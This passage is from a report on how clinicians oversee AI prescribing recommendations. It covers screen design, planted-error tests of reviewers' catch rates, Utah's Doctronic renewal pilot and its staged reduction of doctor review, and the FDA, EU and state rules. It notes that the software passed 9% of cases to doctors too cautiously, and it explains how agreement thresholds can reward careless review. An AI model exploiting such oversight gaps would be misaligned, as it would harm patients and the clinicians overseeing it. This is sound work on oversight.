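Many alerts ask a doctor to type a reason when she refuses the software's advice. On an approval screen, this would make signing a filled-in order even easier by comparison. It would be better to ask for a reason when she accepts something risky, such as a drug that the patient's kidneys can't clear. Even then, a busy doctor can type "ok". A box for the latest kidney result is harder to fill in without looking it up, and the software can compare her entry with the record.

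A related idea is to leave one step of the decision unfinished. Shahar Shelly, a neurologist who developed an AI system for the emergency department at Rambam hospital in Israel, proposed this at a conference in October. He wants to leave deliberate gaps in the reasoning for the doctor to fill, according to *Humans make more mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew article published in partnership with the hospital. He worries mainly that doctors who get constant help will lose the ability to decide for themselves. This is one developer's proposal, and he offered no trial results, but it is easy to try. For a prescription, the software could fill in the drug and duration and leave the dose blank.

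Clinicians with a heavy workload may come to complete all of these steps out of habit. A short experiment with pictures of meals can't show what happens on the two-hundredth prescription of the week. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders the more they received, and forced steps could well lose their effect in the same way. A clinic can slow this down by using forced steps rarely and by asking for a fact that differs from patient to patient.

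The other reason to use them rarely is that they take time. The table applies each design to the lone doctor's 180 recommendations, for which she has 360 minutes. The first figure is the difference Everett and colleagues measured on long diagnostic cases, which could be due to chance. The explanation's 30 seconds is the time it takes to read the 126 extra words in Spitzer's step-by-step format, at about 250 words a minute. The last three times are assumptions.

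| Design | Extra time per item | All 180 items | Only the 18 riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written opinion before seeing the AI's | 57 seconds | 171 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Enforced wait | 30 seconds | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Step-by-step explanation | 30 seconds | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Typed reason | 15 seconds | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| One field left blank | 5 seconds | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
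| Traffic light | 2 seconds | 6 minutes | Under 1 minute |

Applying the first three designs to every item would take 351 of the physician's 360 minutes, while applying them only to the 18 riskiest items would take 35.

### A worked screen for one prescription

A fixed rule would best protect the 74-year-old woman with a bladder infection and weak kidneys, because it works even when the doctor is inattentive at the end of a shift. If the software can read her kidney result, the rule can compare it with the clinic's limit for nitrofurantoin and stop the software from drafting the prescription. But the doctor still has to choose another drug, and other patients will have kidney results that are old or missing.

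The screen should therefore show these facts together, without scrolling or opening another page:

- **The problem:** age 74, two days of pain on passing urine, no fever.
- **Kidney function:** 24 on 3 September, down from 41 in March (a healthy young adult would have about 100).
- **Allergies:** none listed, but the software couldn't read one scanned hospital letter.
- **Other medicines:** only those that affect the choice of antibiotic.
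- **The proposed order:** drug, dose and duration, with the source of the dose, such as "clinic protocol" or "copied from last prescription".
- **What is missing:** no urine culture yet.

The screen shows only facts that could change the order, with no arguments for approving it. It includes the earlier kidney result because a fall from 41 to 24 in six months needs attention whatever the physician prescribes.

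The preset then depends on what the software has found, under the earlier rule that a clinic should prefill an order only where that order is rarely wrong.

| What the software finds | What it presets | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, normal kidney result and no other warning | Nitrofurantoin, ready to sign | None |
| Kidney result old or missing | Nothing; it lists three antibiotics and a blood test | The doctor chooses |
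| Kidney result below the clinic's limit | Nothing; it lists alternatives with doses adjusted for her kidneys | If the doctor still wants nitrofurantoin, she enters the kidney result and a reason, and a pharmacist checks the order |
| Allergy letter that the software can't read | Nothing | The doctor opens the letter or asks the patient about allergies |

The last two rows both apply to this woman, so the doctor has to deal with the letter as well as choose a drug. The screen shouldn't highlight any of the alternatives or always list the same one first. "Call the patient" should take as few clicks as signing, because a doctor with doubts may otherwise sign to get the item out of her queue.

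The extra time is modest if most patients fall into the first row. Suppose 800 of 1,000 women do, as in the earlier example, and the other 200 need a 15-second choice. If 40 of those 200 also need a one-minute second step, the total is 90 minutes, or about 5 seconds per woman across all 1,000. A 30-second wait for everyone would take 500 minutes. If the second step came up for 400 women instead of 40, the clinic would need to check for a faulty rule before blaming its doctors for rushing.

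If doctors can approve orders on a phone, the same facts have to fit on its screen. If they don't fit, the clinic could limit phone approval to the first row, and it should keep the other three rows out of any list that a doctor can sign as a batch.

The hardest patients to protect are the two among those 800 whose kidneys have worsened since a normal test. The screen shows no warning for them, the prescription is ready to sign, and the only clue is the date of the result. That date should be displayed as large as the result. The clinic could also shorten how long a result counts as recent for patients over a certain age, which would move more of them into the second row and take 15 seconds for each.

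## Testing whether approval catches errors, and deciding when to relax it

Even with a well-designed screen, a clinic won't know how many wrong orders its doctors stop until it tests them. Most clinics already have an approval rate, because the records software counts the clicks. This formula shows how little that rate reveals:

A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

A is the approval rate, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, f is the share of right recommendations that the doctor refuses, and c is her catch rate. The first part of the sum covers the right recommendations she approves, and the second covers the wrong ones she lets through. If she never refuses a right one, f is zero and the formula shortens to A = 1 − e × c. With 5% of recommendations wrong, it gives these results:

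| Reviewer | Catch rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every error | 100% | 95% |
| Stops some errors | 40% | 98% |
| Reads nothing | 0% | 100% |

A perfect reviewer's approval rate would average only five points below that of a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, and chance alone can move the rate by several points in a day. A day's 180 recommendations would include 9 wrong ones on average, but the number could range from about 3 to 15, so a perfect reviewer's daily approval rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

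The approval rate becomes less informative as the software improves. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. If a clinic's approval rate rises from 96% to 98% over a year, either the software has improved or the doctors have started checking less.

### Planting errors in a working queue

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, as researchers do in experiments. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to pictures of real bags. A clinic needs stricter safeguards, because a planted order that slips through could reach a patient:

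1. A pharmacist and a senior doctor build each error around an invented patient, so that nobody's treatment depends on the answer.
2. The records software tags the order and blocks it from leaving the clinic. The pharmacy's system blocks the same tag separately, in case the first block fails.
3. As soon as the doctor signs or refuses, a message explains that the item was a test and points out the fact that made the order wrong.
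4. At the end of each day, someone checks where every planted order went. If one has passed the first block, the tests stop until the clinic knows why.

The invented patients have to look real. A clinic can copy an actual patient's record, change the name and other identifying details, and add the error. A doctor who knows all her patients may still notice a stranger, but unfamiliar names are normal when she covers for a colleague.

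The choice of planted errors can make doctors seem far better or worse at catching mistakes than they are. If every planted error were a tenfold overdose, doctors might catch most of them just by noticing the strange number, as the intensive-care doctors in Festor's simulation seem to have done. The clinic should copy the mistakes its software actually makes, which it can collect from corrected orders, pharmacists' phone calls and incident reports. Some errors should be detectable only by checking a test result on another page, and some should be omissions, such as a missing blood test. Reporting these types separately helps, since a catch rate of 60% could mean that doctors stop nearly every wrong dose but almost none of the drugs that don't suit the patient's kidneys.

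The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

Here n is the number of planted errors, c is the expected catch rate, and m is the margin of error the clinic will accept. The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. A catch rate of 50% needs the largest sample, so a clinic that doesn't know its own rate can assume 50%. At that rate, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 planted errors. A margin of 5 points requires about 384.

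Planting 96 errors at two a day takes about ten weeks. Planting them faster would give an answer sooner but could distort it, because a doctor who sees more errors may become warier than she would otherwise be. Two planted errors will hardly change what she sees if 180 recommendations already contain nine real ones, but they double the number of errors if the software is so good that there are only two.

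### Consent and trust

Doctors should know that the tests will happen, though not when. They will probably check more carefully at first, so the clinic could discard the first few weeks of results. If the extra care lasts, the measured catch rate will be higher than it would have been without testing, but patients will be safer.

Secret tests would avoid this problem, but a doctor who discovered one could reasonably suspect the clinic of building a case against her. With open tests, a doctor might mistake a real error for a planted one and not report it. The immediate message largely prevents this, because if no message appears after a wrong order, the recommendation was real.

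The test is too small for managers to rank their doctors by the results. If eight doctors share the 96 errors, each sees 12, and the margin of error on each doctor's catch rate is about 28 points, so most of the ranking would be luck. It makes more sense to show each doctor her own misses privately and give managers only the combined figure. A clinic that wants to publish its results will usually need to consult an ethics committee before starting the test.

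### Checking real orders

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a clinic can have a second doctor review the patient records for a sample of real orders, without seeing the software's recommendations or how the first doctor responded to them. She writes down what she would order, and the clinic examines the differences.

Having a second doctor review approved orders takes a lot of time. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the first doctor catches 40% of the errors, about 3% of the orders she approves are wrong. The second doctor would have to review about 330 approved orders to find ten wrong ones. At four minutes each, that takes 22 hours, and longer if the second doctor misses some errors. The two doctors may also disagree when neither is wrong. At Penda, two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment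 error.

The clicks that the software already records are easier to collect but weaker evidence. An approval after 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the patient's record, but one after four minutes could mean careful reading or a phone call. As with AI-drafted replies to patients, edits don't prove that the doctor caught the error that mattered. A more useful measure is how often doctors open the kidney result before signing an order that depends on it, although almost half the students in Lyell's experiment who opened the right reference still missed the danger.

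The clinic should split all of these results by staffing level, because a yearly average could hide a bad catch rate on days when one doctor covers for two. It would need about 96 planted errors for each kind of day. If the true catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the test would measure the fall to within about 13 points. It could easily miss a fall of 10 points.

### Utah's plan for reducing review

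Utah is testing when doctors can stop reviewing an AI's prescription renewals. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this was the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI could legally take part in decisions about renewals.

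A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The software compares the photograph with a national database of pharmacy records, then asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either recommends renewing the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The list of permitted medicines includes about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

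The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
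| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with the software, but the contract sets no agreement rate that it must reach.

The signed contract counts the first 250 patients in the whole pilot, as does Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, mistakenly reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The state has since adopted a rule close to the one Becker's described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in it, and only with the office's approval.

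Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. But under the contract, doctors review every renewal in that phase, and a state letter from April likewise describes it as review soon after the prescription goes out.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every renewal. TechTarget gives percentages that work out as follows for every 100 requests:

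| Software's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | Agreed | 66 |
| | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor (28) | Agreed | 19 |
| | Thought the software too cautious | 9 |

Some reports give the agreement rate for renewals as 91% and others as 97%. Both figures are correct but measure different things. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. When she wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

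The 91% is the better figure to use. According to this account, a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, and sided with the software in about two-thirds of them. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A blind review of some of those approvals would have shown whether the first doctors were missing errors.

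A higher figure, 99.2%, is how often the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in Doctronic's own earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, which the company included in its proposal to the state. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of those visits, and the study wasn't about renewals.

Even the 91% doesn't show how often the software was wrong. If the doctors never objected to a suitable renewal, e × c is 9%. The software could have been wrong 9% of the time and the doctors caught every error, or wrong 18% of the time and they caught half. It could also have been right every time, with the doctors being too cautious in 9% of cases. The second doctors' opinions somewhat support this last possibility.

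The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the sample was small. Their employer wanted the pilot to advance, and approving readily would have helped, though that doesn't make the physicians dishonest. The state has begun an independent review, which wasn't part of the plan in March, according to Stanford Law School.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, which included pharmacy records and the patient's answers but not necessarily blood tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record could add: recent kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, a new pregnancy, or a note that a specialist had stopped the drug. If such a fact was missing, the software and a careful doctor could easily have made the same mistake, and the results would have counted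 it as agreement.

### What 250 clean reviews can prove

Suppose a tool does better than Doctronic's and doctors find no errors in 250 renewals. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^250, which falls to 5% when e is about 1.2%. So 250 clean reviews rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1.2%. The rate could still be as high as that, in which case a tool that handled 10,000 renewals a year would get about 120 of them wrong.

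This calculation assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they catch only some, the limit is roughly:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ (number of reviews × catch rate)

| Reviewers' catch rate | After 250 reviews with no error found | After 1,250 reviews with no error found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

If reviewers catch one error in five, 1,250 of their reviews provide no more evidence than 250 reviews by people who catch every error. A clinic that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell which row applies, so it has to run the planted-error test before the count.

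Utah's change to 250 prescriptions per group is an improvement, because a good record with eye drops is not evidence of accuracy with blood thinners. But a group may still mix safe and risky drugs. If only 10 of the 250 prescriptions are for one drug, its error rate could be as high as 26% even if all ten reviews find no errors.

The limits also apply only to the software version the doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. These are the hardest cases for the software, and earlier reviews can't show how safely the new version would handle them. A clinic should restart its count after such a change, at least for the kinds of case it affects.

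### The argument over Utah's pilot

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires checking again the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected to learning of the pilot only after the launch.

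The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal-medicine doctors, wrote in June that agreement between doctors and the software doesn't by itself show that the software can safely work alone. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Until that evidence exists, the College wants doctors to keep approving renewals before they go out.

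As explained above, the College is right about agreement rates. But its letter also warns of automation bias, which weakens its own case, because if doctors tend to trust the software too much, their signatures protect patients less than the College hopes. Both concerns are reasons to measure which errors reviewers catch, yet the contract's review plan doesn't include planted errors to test this.

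Utah refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the programme was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answer is reasonable only if the doctors catch most errors. The officials also said that the pilot had to show consistent safety before doctors could do less review.

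A stronger argument for the state is that ordinary renewals often get little review too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinicians covering for colleagues who approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, though it admits that national data on this are limited. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them may go without their medicine if they have to wait for an appointment.

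The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. A renewal tool could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

In the same memorandum, the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It argues that the drug list makes up for this by excluding drugs that need routine blood tests. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the office names kidney tests as relevant to it. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either.

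In the spring, there was little evidence that the pilot was safe or useful. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and said disagreements between doctors and the software carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Those ratings cover only problems that a doctor noticed. A patient who feels dizzy on a renewed blood-pressure tablet may never link the dizziness to the tablet or report it. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

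Oskowitz has claimed that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The published results can't support that, because they don't compare it with ordinary renewals. A fair test would put the same requests, some with planted errors, through both the software and a normal practice's queue. Outside doctors with access to the full records would then judge both sets of decisions.

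### Changes since June

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state has instead tightened some rules. Besides counting the 250 separately for each group of medicines, it removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The memorandum also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners see a doctor and have a kidney test at about 90 days, then have a physician review twice a year.

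The contract's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs the state's approval. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme.

Utah also approved three new pilots in October. One, from August AI, renews prescriptions much as Doctronic's does. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), prescribers will at first review its renewals before they are issued, and in later phases only afterwards. Another, from Nolla Health, goes further by letting software choose a new treatment for acne. Doctors will review the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly, then check at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which addresses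 part of the board's complaint about Doctronic.

For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. If each caught 60% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84%, but they would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same errors. To advance, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, a fixed rule such as not treating pregnant patients.

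The 95% threshold could reward careless review. Suppose 5% of the software's prescriptions are wrong. If doctors caught every error and also rejected 1% of the good prescriptions, they would agree with the software 94% of the time, and it would fail. If they approved everything without reading it, agreement would be 100% and the software would pass. The hard-stop requirement is a better test because an auditor can check it against the record without relying on the doctors' judgement.

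### Deciding when to review less

There is still a good case for sampling once a tool has proved reliable, because reviewing everything uses time that doctors could spend on sicker patients. A clinic can work out how much time it takes to stop one wrong order:

minutes per error stopped = minutes per review ÷ (share wrong × catch rate)

With two-minute reviews and a catch rate of 40%, the results are:

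| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Time to stop one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 minutes |
| 1% | 500 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours |

In the earlier example, the clinic was willing to spend two hours to prevent an error of moderate harm and ten hours to prevent a serious one. On that basis, it would review everything if 5% of recommendations were wrong. At 1%, it would keep full review only for drugs that can do serious harm, and at 0.1% it would review only a sample of recommendations for every drug.

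Review also looks less worthwhile when doctors do it poorly. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, raising the share of errors that doctors catch from 40% to 80% cuts the review time per error stopped from 500 minutes to 250. A clinic whose doctors rarely stop a recommendation should therefore find out whether errors are rare or the doctors are missing them, since only a low error rate is a reason to review less.

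The number of orders in the sample matters more than the percentage. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them wrong, and doctors check a tenth of them and catch 60% of the errors in those they check. They would find no errors in 55% of months. If the error rate tripled, they would still find none in 16% of months, but they would probably find one within two months. At a practice with 200 renewals a month, 10% is only 20 checks, which would find no errors in almost nine months out of ten at the original error rate. A small practice should check a fixed number instead, and check the riskiest drugs more often.

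The clinic should also decide in advance what would bring full review back. In Utah's newer pilots, a severe adverse event or a critical system failure returns every case to a doctor. A clinic could add smaller triggers, such as two wrong orders in one month's sample, a new version of the software or a change in the source of its laboratory data.

### Repeating the test

A good catch rate may not last, because doctors who rely on software can lose the skills they need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

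The study didn't assign centres at random, so it doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall. A heavier workload or different patients could explain some of it. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also different from checking a prescription. But if skills can fade within months, a clinic shouldn't rely on a catch rate it measured two years ago. Repeating the test every six months would be a sensible starting point.

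Each round could include some invented patients for whom the software makes no recommendation, so that the doctor has to choose the treatment herself. If she still prescribes well for them but catches fewer planted errors than before, she is probably checking less, and more time or a better screen may help. If she does worse on both, she may be losing her skill at prescribing and need regular practice without the software.

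## Meeting the legal duties and knowing who is liable

A clinic that has measured how often its doctors catch wrong recommendations knows how much their approval protects patients. Regulators rarely have that figure, yet US and European rules still rely on a clinician's review. In the United States, whether the software counts as a medical device can depend on whether the clinician has a chance to review its advice.

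### How review keeps software out of device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016, and the agency explains how it reads that exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current text dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

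1. It doesn't analyse medical images, ECG tracings or similar signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results in the record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

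A tool that proposes nitrofurantoin from a patient's symptoms and kidney result would meet the first two criteria, because a single laboratory result in the record counts as medical information.

Two of FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks depression treatments. Neither supports an urgent decision, and both draw on databases of clinical studies. The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies the ones that best match the patient. The depression tool does none of this, so it is a device.

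The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or corrupted data for the doctor. For the woman with a bladder infection, the screen would show that the software couldn't read the scanned letter.

The exemption depends on what the maker intends and discloses, so a doctor who never reads the software's reasons doesn't change its status. In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes the professional has "sufficient time and training", but the criteria don't require anyone to measure that time. A tool could stay exempt in a clinic where a doctor has two minutes for each recommendation. Jabbour's experiment with a biased model suggests that reasons may not help her much even when she has enough time. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that doctors catch the tool's errors.

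### What FDA changed in January 2026

Law firms have described FDA's new *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance in conflicting ways, but comparing it with the 2022 version settles most of the disagreement.

| Subject | 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
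| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and no longer appear in FDA's definition of criterion 3 |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| Statement that a single output may make automation bias more likely | Included | Removed |

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley tells clients that software giving a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS". Covington, another law firm, says that FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it against some of these tools. The text of FDA's guidance supports Covington. These tools remain devices, and FDA could start enforcing the rules again because the guidance isn't binding.

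FDA will leave alone a tool that recommends a single option only if no other option is appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that a tool that shows one option still fails the third criterion if others would also be suitable. FDA's examples of tools it will leave alone include one that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But several antibiotics can treat most bladder infections, so a filled-in prescription for nitrofurantoin might not qualify. FDA doesn't explain how to judge whether only one option is appropriate, as the law firm Polsinelli notes in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

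A list of three antibiotics more clearly meets the third criterion. However, none of the four criteria covers what one click does, so a vendor could list three drugs and still preselect one.

FDA's 2022 text excluded urgent decisions under both the third and fourth criteria, and FDA has since removed the exclusion from the third. Covington correctly reports the removal but also says that FDA added the limit to the fourth criterion, where it already existed. Polsinelli noticed that the 6 January text still tied urgency to the third criterion in at least one place. In the 29 January text, ten examples of devices still fail "Criterion 3 or 4" because they give a specific output and support an urgent decision. Most likely, the specific output fails the third criterion and the urgency fails the fourth. An example about insulin doses supports this reading, because FDA counts urgency only against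 the fourth criterion in that example.

Little has changed in practice for urgent care. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is still a device, though FDA gives no general cut-off for what counts as urgent. FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. A doctor with an overloaded queue may not have time to do this for a routine prescription either, but FDA considers the decision the software is meant for, not the clinic's staffing.

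In 2022, FDA wrote that a user is more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. That statement, since removed, matters most for filled-in orders. The evidence for it is mixed, because in the few relevant cases in Spitzer's experiment, a list misled radiologists more often than a single short answer did.

Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, from 2004. This criticism of the citation is fair, but later experiments such as Lyell's give better evidence that the bias exists. FDA also claims that urgency increases the bias, but Rosbach's countdown experiment gives that claim only mixed support.

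Covington also points out that the guidance does not address AI, including AI-written prescription renewals. A clinic buying such a tool should ask the vendor in writing whether it considers the product exempt, a device for which FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements, or a device that FDA has cleared.

### What European law will require, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the risk of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

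A refusal button on an approval screen isn't enough if the doctor can't tell when to press it. Treatment is also harder to reverse than a score on a screen. A doctor can cancel a prescription before the pharmacist fills it, but she can't undo a dose the patient has already taken. A clinic might hold risky orders for a few minutes after the doctor signs them so that she has time to cancel.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify how many staff are needed or how long they should spend on each decision. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to check each recommendation, but hospitals can't yet know whether a court would agree.

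Most medical AI will fall under these rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which is true of the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which makers can certify themselves, may not be covered.

The duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the Act's separate list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, the date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most tools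 already on the market when the duties start will be covered only if their makers significantly change the design.

The duties themselves could also change before 2028. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices largely out of the AI Act, but Parliament and the member states didn't adopt this in the Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already protects people equally well.

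A separate reform of device law is under way. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Its position isn't law, so for now a hospital should plan for Article 14 to apply from August 2028.

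EU data-protection law already makes careless approval legally risky. Holm and colleagues explain that it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. Official guidance applies this right to access to health services. Under that guidance, human involvement must be meaningful, and the person involved must consider all the relevant data and be able to change the decision. A doctor who signs twenty orders without opening a record would struggle to meet that standard. The right does have exceptions, such as when the patient gives explicit consent.

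The Omnibus weakened another duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A short course might satisfy the new wording, but in Qazi's first trial, flawed advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had been trained.

### State laws that require a clinician's review

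Several US states require clinician review by law. Under Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if she acts within her licence and reviews all records created with AI. Her review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell patients that she uses AI for this purpose.

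A narrower Illinois law, passed in August 2025, lets a therapist use AI-generated treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's care, but not if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic that removes the label because a doctor clicked "send" is therefore relying on her having read the message. Another California law, SB 1120, requires health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Utah's agreement with Doctronic instead reduces review in stages.

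A clinic that let software issue orders with no clinician involved would break these laws. They are less useful against a doctor who signs without reading, because her signature looks the same whether or not she read the recommendation. None of the four laws sets a minimum time for review, limits how many items one clinician may approve, or protects a clinician whose employer penalises her for overriding the software.

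A clinic can put those protections in its own policy. For the lone doctor in the earlier example, it could set a limit of 90 recommendations a day, which leaves four minutes for each. The rest could go to another clinician or the next day's queue, with urgent items first. The clinic could also promise not to penalize anyone for an override that a colleague judges reasonable.

### Liability for accepting and for refusing

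In a US malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused harm. Following the software isn't a defence in itself. If the doctor signs the nitrofurantoin prescription and the woman comes to harm, her lawyer will point out that the kidney result was in the record. The doctor has a better defence if the only warning was in a letter that there was no reason for either the doctor or the software to open.

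Holm and colleagues describe a harder case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department consults an AI about a patient with chest pain, as her department's guideline requires. She has been told the AI is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives condition A a 76% likelihood and recommends the treatment for A, which fits the symptoms. The patient has condition E, one of several unlikely possibilities, and the treatment for A is dangerous for people with E.

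Under ordinary negligence standards, the junior doctor is at fault if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues think this is unfair, because the hospital gave her little time and told her to trust the system. Overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They accept that a doctor could be negligent for following obviously flawed advice, but think most doctors in her position wouldn't be negligent.

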